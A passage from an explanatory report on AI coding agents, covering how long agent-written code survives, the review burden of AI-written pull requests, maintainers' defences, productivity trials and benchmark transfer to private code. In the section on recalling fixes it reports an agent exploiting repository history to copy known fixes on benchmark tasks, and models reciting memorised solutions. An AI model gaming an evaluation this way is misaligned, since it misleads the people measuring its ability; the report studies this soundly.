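| Devin | Repositories | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Supervised agents | Lines | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Supervised agents | Pull requests | 13 | 9 | 0 |
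| Supervised agents | Repositories | 13 | 9 | 0 |

When lines are grouped by repository, only three analyses suggest that projects soon rewrite Devin's code, though someone who treated the lines as independent would probably reach that conclusion. Three such results could easily occur by chance. Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels on the pull requests 500 times, so that any difference had to be accidental, and at least three appeared in 35% of the shuffles.

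Grouping by repository widens the 95% interval for Devin's ratio of 0.90 from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. The standard error becomes almost 50 times as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the roughly 466,000 lines in this comparison provide about as much information as 200 independent lines.

None of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with people's code within the same repositories found a difference in how fast the two changed. This doesn't prove that Devin's code lasts as long, because only 31 repositories contain both kinds, and such a comparison could reliably detect a difference only if one kind changed about three times as fast as the other.

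### What held up

The result for the supervised agents is much more stable. Their code changed later than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses, showed no clear difference in 19, and changed sooner in one. That one analysis tracked lines by number, a method that is usually wrong. This is good evidence against the idea that projects soon rewrite the code they accept from these agents.

Most of that evidence concerns Copilot. Lines written by Copilot were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories, while the results for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were each compatible with no difference. This may be because Copilot writes more durable code, or because developers give it work that rarely needs revisiting. The researchers controlled for the age of each file, how often it changed, and whether it was new or contained tests, but had no data on the task.

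It is plausible that agent code needs modestly more bug fixes than human code, but nobody has established this. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when they used keyword rules to identify corrections and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither ratio differs clearly from 1. The language-model result deserves more weight, because the models' labels matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other, while the keyword rules did much worse. It is also close to Xia and Miller's ratio of 1.49. However, after a correction for the models' labeling errors, about a quarter of the commits that changed code were bug fixes, for both agent and human code.

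### Who makes the later changes

In the reanalysis, people made 87.7% of the commits that later changed agent-written code. That share fell to 83.7% when the researchers also treated commits naming an agent as co-author as agent commits, and people stayed in the majority under every counting method. The true share of purely human work is probably lower, because some agents commit under only the developer's name.

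Takerngsaksiri and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that the agent that wrote the code also made 69.6% of the fixes to it. But they counted only confirmed fixes within 30 days, and their data lacked many human pull requests. An agent's early fixes can also be part of the original task. Devin changed its own code a median of 2.8 days after the merge, and in a sample of 20 such commits, 14 continued the same task or a series of similar ones. Copilot typically returned to its code after six weeks, usually to do something new.

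Newer data suggest that agents are doing more of the work of maintaining agent-written code. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to lines written by agents. They chose projects that used agents regularly and followed them until May 2026, so the higher figure may reflect heavier use as well as better agents. Even in these projects, people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written code. In months after agents had written a larger share of a project's code, corrections also made up a larger share of people's commits.

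### Citing a merged pull request

Someone who cites a merged pull request as proof of quality should at least check what has happened to it since. A revert or a fix is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is weak evidence of quality at first, because most changes, good or bad, go a month without a recorded fix. If 2% of good changes and 10% of poor ones need a fix within 30 days, a good change is only 1.09 times as likely as a poor one to go a month without a fix (98% versus 90%).

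How unusual it is for a line to survive also depends on how much of the other code in the same project changed. In wandb/weave, a tool for developing AI applications, 17% of the supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93% of the human lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, which makes QR codes, 73% of the agents' lines changed, compared with 1% of the human lines. An agent's line that survived for six months would therefore be more unusual in mini-qr than in weave.

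None of these studies covers code that maintainers rejected, so they can't show how good an agent's output is before review. They also cover old models. The AIDev pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and nearly all of the supervised agents' pull requests in the reanalysis were merged between May and July 2025, about a year before Claude Fable 5 ported Bun. Only Xia and Miller's data extend into 2026. Newer pull requests from the same projects wouldn't update the result for Devin, because it opened pull requests in only six of the 215 repositories between January and June 2026, and 93% of those pull requests were in one repository.

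## What do AI-written pull requests cost the people who review them?

With a coding agent, a contributor can turn a one-sentence prompt into a pull request with tests and a long description within minutes. Someone else then has to check whether the change is correct, which still takes about as long as it ever did, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Toub estimated that each of the pull requests he had started from his phone would take 30 to 60 minutes to review.

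### The review time behind one accepted change

Suppose a careful review takes 30 minutes, whether or not the maintainer then accepts the change. If maintainers merge a share $p$ of the pull requests they review, each accepted change costs them on average

$$\frac{30}{p}\ \text{minutes}$$

If each pull request takes 30 minutes to review, reviewers spend about 43 minutes per merged pull request at a merge rate of 70%, which is close to the Copilot agent's rate in dotnet/runtime, and 10 hours at a merge rate of 5%. Readers can't work out this time from one showcased success, because it leaves out the rejected changes and reviewers rarely record their time.

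Maintainers can spend less time on review by rejecting bad pull requests quickly. The last column assumes that each rejection takes only two minutes.

| Merge rate | Cost per accepted change, 30 minutes for every review | Cost if each rejection takes 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 43 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 30% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 5% | 10 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |

When most pull requests are bad, review time depends mainly on how fast a maintainer can recognise the bad ones. This is difficult with generated code because it usually looks plausible. A maintainer may need most of the 30 minutes to discover that a tidy, working change solves a problem nobody has. Maintainers who reject quickly also lose some good changes.

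It is worth spending 43 minutes on a fix that would have taken the maintainer a day, but not on a corrected spelling mistake. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected developers' complaints from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for open-source mentors, including one that rejecting generated pull requests takes longer than writing the code would. The 30 minutes covers only one round of review, and the agent's pull requests in dotnet/runtime drew more comments than human ones.

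### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop, their name for low-value generated contributions sent with little or no human checking, often by adding a label or putting a word such as "slop" in the title. Removing false matches left 1,786 pull requests from July 2024 to July 2026.

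They found only a few of these pull requests a month until mid-2025, then 13 in September, 50 in October and 62 in January 2026. The number peaked at 342 in May and stayed above 320 in June and July. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 (0.6%) and usually closed the others within hours. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

Most of these pull requests were small. The median one changed 37 lines in two files. The median was also two files in the pre-AI data that Raskin and colleagues used for comparison. Two-thirds of the pull requests linked to an issue in the project's tracker.

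Maintainers often gave no reason for closing or flagging a pull request. According to the paper's summary, this happened in most cases, but its table lists only 439 such pull requests, about a quarter of the total, and 339 of those came from two repositories. When maintainers gave reasons, the most common were a breach of the project's AI policy (141), changes that made no sense to them (122) and code that looked AI-generated (117). The researchers suggest the silence may come from fatigue, though some projects may have decided not to answer such contributors.

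The sample contains only pull requests that maintainers called "slop", a label they mostly use for changes they are rejecting, so the 0.6% merge rate is almost no evidence about AI-written pull requests in general. Maintainers may also apply the label to poor work that a beginner wrote by hand. But the search misses every project that closes AI-written pull requests without calling them slop, so the true number of such pull requests is probably higher. Some of the growth may come from more people using the word.

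Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests. Two of them, huggingface/transformers (a library of AI models) and pallets/click (a Python tool for building command-line programs), accounted for 42% of the sample.

Afroz and colleagues avoided the problem of labels by studying all pull requests in 294 widely used projects. They used data from earlier years to predict how 2025 would have gone without a change, then compared that with what happened. Projects received more pull requests than predicted and merged a smaller share. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18% below the prediction. This fits the maintainers' complaints, but the method can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that year. The rate could also have fallen because overloaded reviewers rejected more, even if the code was no worse.

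*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October 2026 Linux Foundation survey in which 234 maintainers estimated that about one in four pull requests were "low quality or AI-generated". The estimate was close to a third for projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers of those projects worried most about burnout, while maintainers of smaller projects worried most about code quality. The category includes good AI-written fixes as well as bad human-written ones, so the one-in-four figure isn't an estimate of slop.

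### Two maintainers, two queues

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a query engine that other data software builds on. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, he reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October (Lamb, 2026). At 30 minutes each, reading the extra 200 once would take 100 hours. The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

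Lamb used to feel that anyone who had learned enough to write a pull request deserved a proper review. He gave up on this when there were too many pull requests, which he found "deeply demotivating". In his experience, many changes are correct but solve the wrong problem or treat a symptom. His comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, so a review can turn into a conversation with someone else's agent.

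DataFusion has since limited outside contributors to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts, and it declines work from unsupervised agents. A script identifies unusually prolific authors, and maintainers close pull requests more readily when those authors don't answer questions properly. The project also moved its automatic tests to contributors' own copies of the repository, because on some days the shared test machines had taken more than seven hours to start a job.

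Lamb also asks for changes much more often, sometimes with good results. One pull request began with over 1,200 lines of tests and code. After several revisions, the project merged a 191-line version that showed the new behaviour clearly.

Miguel de Icaza has had a much better experience with SwiftTerm, his library for building terminal programs. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. The early AI-written fixes he saw, mostly in other people's copies of the project, covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year the fixes have become roughly right, though many still need work. He is grateful that he now often gets a detailed pull request instead of a bug report that he might look at if he had a free evening.

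De Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review a change before he reads it line by line. The models often find design faults and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He then tells the contributor what to fix, or finishes the work himself if the contributor has disappeared. He pays for the models, so he is spending money to save some of the time he would spend on review.

The two accounts differ partly because of who sends the code. De Icaza assumes that every pull request comes from a user who ran into a real problem. Lamb can't assume that, since some accounts contributing to DataFusion have sent pull requests to more than 20 projects in a month. Lamb's earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), ranks pull requests from actual users first, so the two might agree about the same contributor. De Icaza doesn't say how many pull requests he gets, and he acknowledges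 that his approach is harder for projects with few, overworked maintainers. He also has an interest in the debate, because the Godot game engine project rejected a fix of his after he disclosed how he had used AI.

### Caps, closed doors and maintainers' own agents

GitHub has built some of these defences into its site. GitHub (2026) announced in February that maintainers could restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or switch them off. In June it added limits on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a repository at once, with exceptions for people the project trusts. In August it extended these limits so that an organisation can set a limit for all its repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

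When a project caps the number of pull requests per contributor, contributors have to choose which of their changes matter most. The cap does little against someone who sends one pull request to each of several hundred projects, and GitHub says it is still looking for ways to deal with that.

Some projects no longer take outside code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes each outside pull request and turns it into a bug report or a discussion. The maintainers still get the user's account of what went wrong, which they can't easily produce themselves, and they can have their own agent write the code.

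Vercel, a web hosting company, went further with its AI SDK, a library for building AI applications. By late June the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. Vercel built a set of agents that reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them before a person merges anything. Four weeks later, it reported that the agents wrote 25 to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closed 70 to 80% of issues. A Vercel engineer said the team learns to trust one agent setup by watching its record, which it can't do with a stranger's setup. That makes sense, but four weeks is a short trial, and some of the closed issues may not have been solved.

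In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four maintainers said they use AI tools to help check contributions. But Lamb has noticed maintainers approving changes seemingly because an agent approved them, and thinks this has made the code worse.

Restricting contributions also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Lamb now gives priority to previous contributors and established accounts, and admits that this makes it harder for a new person to build a record. Contributors eventually become maintainers, so a project that turns newcomers away may have fewer reviewers in a few years.

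The problem can also ease. In January 2026, the data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, because AI-generated security reports had overwhelmed the project. By April its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the slop had stopped and the project was getting a growing number of very good reports, nearly all made with AI. Better models and the end of the payments may both have helped.

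### Does faster writing save time overall?

In early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers to work on tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

The result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

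METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI would likely have saved the most time on those tasks. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how long each task took. In a progress report, METR concluded that newer models seem to speed developers up substantially. Both trials timed the person doing the task, so they didn't measure how much work the results created for reviewers.

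*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
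| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The company received 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also tripled, the monthly number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

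The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. Automated reviews and these silent approvals covered the remaining pull requests.

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work or in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. This is some evidence that quality didn't collapse in the short term. The researchers can't attribute the whole doubling to AI. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month gives an increase of about 1.5 times from adopting and using the tools. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest, so most companies would probably see smaller gains.

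In open-source projects, by contrast, human review of agent pull requests may be becoming more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of merged agent pull requests on GitHub had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests. They warn that whether agent pull requests get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer.

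In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers to find out what reaches users. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Those who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, opened about 150% more pull requests, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

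Their explanation is that people still do the later steps, such as review, and that more code can't replace this work. They put the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. To see what this means, take a single stage where code $X$ and human effort $H$ count equally and both start at 1. Output is then

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

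where the exponent $-3$ comes from $(0.25-1)/0.25$. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code it would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the limit explains why adding more code soon stops helping.

Counting releases may understate the gain because it ignores how much each release improves. Bun 1.4, which fixed over 2,900 issues, would count the same as a release that fixed one issue. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, with no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

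### When a pull request no longer shows effort

The flood of AI-written pull requests also makes a pull request less useful as evidence of its author's commitment to the project. Lamb points out that opening one used to take substantial effort, which showed that commitment.

Suppose a project has 50 users who want to improve it, and 950 other people want a merged contribution for their CV. If a plausible pull request takes a weekend to write, 40 of the users and 10 of the others send one, so 80% come from people who care about the project. If it takes five minutes, 45 users and 180 others send one, and the share falls to 20%. The maintainer can then no longer assume that someone who sends a plausible pull request probably cares about the project, and has to read the code or investigate the author to find out.

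Some people do send AI-written pull requests to improve their CVs, though nobody has measured how common this is. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, says merged contributions help developers find work because GitHub displays them on a developer's profile and recruiters look at them. A contributor with no known connection to Neil's project had sent three pull requests in which Claude corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. Neil closed all three without comment because he didn't want to reward people for asking a model to fix typos. A study of merge rates would count them as failures by Claude, even though the corrections were right.

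Lamb found that some accounts had submitted over 500 pull requests. If maintainers spent 30 minutes reviewing each of 500 pull requests, they would spend 250 hours in total. At a merge rate of 5%, the account would have 25 merged contributions to list, and an employer would have to search for the other 475. The list would be accurate, but the employer would learn little from it about the developer's skill or the model's reliability.

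Projects' defences also change the merge rate, even when the models stay the same. A cap on pull requests can raise it, because contributors send only their best work, while a rule that closes every outside pull request lowers it to zero. Failures may also become harder to count. Seven of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample disappeared from GitHub before the researchers could read them. GitHub announced in June that administrators would soon be able to archive low-quality pull requests, which hides them from the main list. If a project merged 60 pull requests, closed 140 and archived 100 of the closed ones, counting only the visible ones would give a merge rate of 60% instead of 30%.

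## Do results in one codebase carry over to another?

Whether a project merges an AI-written change depends on the code the agent has to work with as well as on the project's rules and reviewers. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that in some repositories every model tested in 2025 solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models solved more than half. Judging an agent by its results in one of the easier repositories would have led to far too high an estimate of its performance in the harder ones.

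It is hard to tell in advance how smoothly a repository will take in pull requests. Farrag reviews research that found that repositories differ a lot in this, and that the differences matter more for agent pull requests than for human ones. Large differences remained after the researchers adjusted for codebase size and age.

### Language, age, tests and build

In Scale's 2025 tests, some models solved over 30% of tasks in Go and Python. In JavaScript and TypeScript, results ranged from almost zero to over 30%, depending on the model. A success in Python could therefore overstate what the same agent would do in JavaScript. A shortage of training data can't fully explain this difference, because there is an enormous amount of public JavaScript. A success in Python would probably overstate an agent's ability even more for a rare language, or one a company invented for its own use, but Scale's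 benchmark has no tasks in such languages.

Success in a young project probably overstates what an agent can do in an old one, because old code tends to collect special cases whose reasons nobody wrote down, but the evidence for this is weak. Among Microsoft's repositories, a fairly young one had the lowest merge rate and a decades-old one did well. Age can also help an agent in public code, because a model's training data probably includes more of a project that has been popular for fifteen years.

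Good tests let an agent find its own mistakes, so a showcase like the Bun port overstates how well agents will do in codebases with few tests. Having few tests can also hide the drop in performance, because an agent that breaks something no test covers appears to have succeeded. The agent may look better in a badly tested codebase than in a well-tested one until users find the faults.

Benchmark scores can also overstate how well a model will do on a program that is hard to build. Scale's engineers prepared an environment for each project in which the code and its tests run immediately, and few old company systems come with one. Setup problems can also make a model look worse than it is. People who judged Copilot by its first month in dotnet/runtime, when it couldn't build the project, underestimated it. Morph, a company that sells coding models and tools, reports that one program for running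 Scale's benchmark waited only 60 seconds for the tests, so a correct solution in a project with slow tests could count as a failure without any error message.

### Repository size and existing code

A larger codebase has more functions that a new change should reuse and more conventions, many of them unwritten, that it should follow. In October 2026, Farrag tested whether reviewers have to point contributors to existing code more often in larger repositories.

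Farrag's program picked out the names of files, functions and classes in each review comment and looked them up in the repository as it stood before the change. It counted a comment if a name belonged to something the pull request hadn't touched. For example, one reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", which referred to a function in another file. Some names could match by coincidence, so Farrag also looked them up in unrelated repositories of similar size. There, 1.1% of the comments matched, compared with 6.5% in their own repository.

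Comments on agent pull requests name such code more often in larger repositories. In a repository with ten times as many code files, the odds that a comment does so are 1.35 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59), so a rate of 6.5% in one repository predicts about 8.6% in one ten times its size. Most of the rise seems to come between small repositories (under 300 code files) and mid-sized ones (up to 3,000). For larger repositories, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the rise continues.

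Comments on human pull requests rose with repository size much as comments on agents' pull requests did. The main comparison found a slightly steeper rise for agents, but the difference disappeared in several other reasonable analyses. Agents may therefore have no special weakness in large codebases, at least by this measure. Larger repositories may just have more code for reviewers to mention. The program also found fewer than half of the references in a checked sample, and Farrag couldn't tell whether it missed more in larger repositories.

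Reviewers on a mid-sized codebase should still expect to supply more project knowledge than a showcase from a small repository suggests. An instruction file may not spare them this work. Farrag found no clear sign that the work grew with codebase size any differently in repositories that had such a file. These files mostly describe conventions and architecture, but 58% of the review comments that pointed to existing code named a particular function, class or other definition.

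### Recalling a fix

AI developers train models on public text, including a great deal of GitHub. If a model is trained after someone fixes a bug, its training data may include the bug report, the fix and the release notes. When a benchmark includes the same bug, the model can reproduce the published fix. Its answer passes the tests and looks like the result of debugging. A private codebase has no published fix to reproduce, so public scores of this kind overstate how well the model would do there.

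Remembering a single name from a codebase can be enough to pass a task. One task in SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark that METR used, comes from the web framework Django. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for, so someone who knew only the description could fix the problem properly and still fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the task, wrote that such a parameter had perhaps been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

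An agent may also be able to look up the answer. The SWE-Bench Pro environments contained each project's full history, including the commit with the fix. Morph cites a developer's bug report, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks.

A model can't write a live pull request by recalling the fix, because nobody has written it yet. ngxson's WebAssembly routines, for example, were new when R1 wrote them. But a model working on a popular project has usually been trained on much of its code, its documentation and years of earlier fixes, and it won't have that familiarity with a private codebase.

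To see how much recall can raise a benchmark score, suppose that a model recalls the fix for a share $r$ of the tasks and solves a share $a$ of the rest by working them out. Its score is

$$s = r + (1-r)\,a$$

A model that can work out half of the tasks in a public codebase and recalls the fixes for a fifth of the rest would score 60%. On private code of equal difficulty, where it has no fixes to recall, it would score 50%.

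The most direct way to test models for recall of a benchmark is to question them about its tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. One judge model recorded how much each answer revealed beyond what was in the questions, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint.

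These answers prove that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points that added to their scores. A model that remembers a fix might have been able to work it out anyway, and one that can't recite a fix may still benefit from having read it. Researchers can better estimate the effect by comparing a model's results on bugs fixed before and after its training data ends, or on public and private code.

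### Two flawed benchmarks

OpenAI began to suspect that GPT-5.2 was recalling solutions when it solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required details that the description left out. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different function name fails. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one task describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests cover three.

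OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or person. Yet Morph lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, or about 25 failures in 500 tasks. Even if all 25 were among the 82 flawed tasks, the model must have passed the other 57. It may have remembered the missing details or be good at guessing what a project's developers would call things. OpenAI's reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. Only skill at guessing names would help much in a private codebase, and only if its developers name things in the usual way.

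In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, because it had found fewer and milder cases of models recalling fixes there, and no model could reproduce a complete one. By July the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June, according to The Decoder.

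The flaws distort scores in both directions. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions make models fail tasks they solved sensibly. Tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found this problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. In September, Scale released a second version, which has 642 validated public tasks and requires agents to work offline.

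### Public and private scores

SWE-Bench Pro is still useful for comparing public and private code. Its public tasks come from 11 open-source repositories, whose licences Scale hoped would discourage companies from training on them. Another 276 tasks come from 18 startups' private codebases. Morph copied the private scores from Scale's leaderboard in September 2026. The table lists the four models that Scale ran with the same agent software on both sets. The margins in the fourth column combine the published margins for the two scores. The last column shows how many public fixes a model would have to recall if recall alone caused the drop, calculated with the formula above.

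| Model | Public | Private | Drop in points | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 | 28% |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 | 9% |

All four models did worse on private code, although for Claude Opus 4.6 the drop could be due to chance. Recall probably caused only part of the drop. The startups' tasks may also be harder, or in languages that the models handle less well. OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks, so the private ones could have more broken tests or fewer. All four models faced the same tasks, so their drops aren't independent evidence.

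GPT-5.4 lost 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 between the public and private tasks. Harder tasks would presumably hurt similar models about equally, so the gap suggests that something besides difficulty is involved, though the margins of error are wide. GPT-5.4 also fell from second on the public tasks to last of these four on the private ones, so a team can't assume that the best model on public code will be the best on its own code.

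Newer models have no private scores on this leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in Anthropic's own setup, but that score isn't comparable with Scale's because companies tune their own agent software. Morph notes that GPT-5.2 Codex scored 15 points higher in OpenAI's setup than in Scale's.

### An average from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the latter result as a 75% failure rate on complex coding.

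The 46% average doesn't match the success rate for either kind of work, and it depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a company had only these two kinds of work and the same success rates. It would report 46% if 39% of its tasks were monitoring, 74% if 90% were, and 30% if 10% were, although the agent would be equally good in all three cases. For a team that mostly writes serving code, 25% is a better starting estimate than 46%.

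The differences between kinds of work within one company are larger than any public-to-private drop in the table above. So a reader should probably ask whether a showcase involved a similar task before asking whether it came from a similar codebase. Monitoring a training run mostly means reading logs and reacting to known signs of trouble. Code that serves models has to be both correct and fast, and measuring speed was also a problem for Copilot in dotnet/runtime.

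OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and they know their company's models unusually well. Both facts probably make the rates higher than a new user would see.

### Why results may carry over better now

Scores on the startups' private code have risen fast. In 2025 GPT-5 solved 14.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8%, while the models in the table solved 43 to 52%. Recall of public fixes can't explain these gains, because the code was never public. A more generous setup explains some of the rise. GPT-5's listed public score has gone from 23.1% to 41.8%, and Scale allowed some runs only 50 turns and others 250. If GPT-5's private score had grown in the same proportion, it would be about 27%. Muse Spark 1.1 still scores almost twice that.

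OpenAI's agents also improved on the company's internal work, completing 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. Agents have also done substantial work on programs as different as a JavaScript runtime, a C compiler and the Linux kernel.

Stronger models also seem to vary less between codebases. In Scale's 2025 tests, the best models performed fairly evenly across languages and repositories, while smaller ones did moderately well in some repositories and failed almost completely in others. If this pattern has continued, one success with a current model is better evidence of how it will do in other codebases than the same success would have been in 2025.

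A team can remove some of the remaining differences, as the dotnet/runtime team did by giving the agent a working build and written instructions. The working build is more likely to help, because instruction files have had mixed results elsewhere.

These arguments make it hard to dismiss a good showcase as memorisation. They give much weaker support for expecting a particular success rate, because even the best models in Scale's private tests failed about half the time.

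### One admired pull request and an old private codebase

A hypothetical insurance company has a fifteen-year-old claims system with 600,000 lines of Java and few tests. Its developers admire a pull request in which an agent fixed a date bug in a popular Python library. The change was 120 lines long, the library's tests passed, and a maintainer merged it the same day.

The team can reasonably expect a current agent to navigate the claims system, trace some clearly described bugs to their cause and write plausible fixes. Models now solve about half of the tasks in private codebases on Scale's benchmark, so unfamiliar code alone no longer prevents them from succeeding. The team can also expect the agent to do best on tasks that are easy in the same way as the library's bug, with a precise description, a small change and an automatic check of the result.

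The team shouldn't expect the same success rate. Scale's private tasks came with a working build, written requirements and tests, most of which the claims system lacks. That should lower the rate, while newer models should do better than those in the table. Nobody has measured either effect for a system like this, so any rate from a quarter to three-quarters would be unsurprising. The team also shouldn't expect passing tests to show much about whether a change is correct, or the agent to know that a strange-looking rule exists because of a contract signed in 2014. Reviewers will have to catch such mistakes, so review will take longer than the maintainer's same-day merge suggests.

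A trial with 20 tasks would give a team a better idea of whether results from other codebases carry over to its own. The team should choose the tasks from its backlog before running the agent, ten in parts of the system that have tests and ten in parts that don't. For each task, someone writes a check that the agent never sees. The team then records whether it would accept the change, how long the review took and when a person had to step in. Using only one codebase would be a serious weakness in a study of agents in general, but this team only needs to know how the agent performs on its own code.

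Suppose the team accepts eight changes from the tested parts and two from the untested parts. The overall rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 73%, hardly narrower than the team's initial guess. The difference between the parts is more informative, because one this large would occur only about 2% of the time if the agent were equally good in both. The team could start giving the agent work in the tested parts and write tests for the others before trying again. Before doing either, it should read the logs of the ten failures, since some may have happened only because the agent couldn't build the program.
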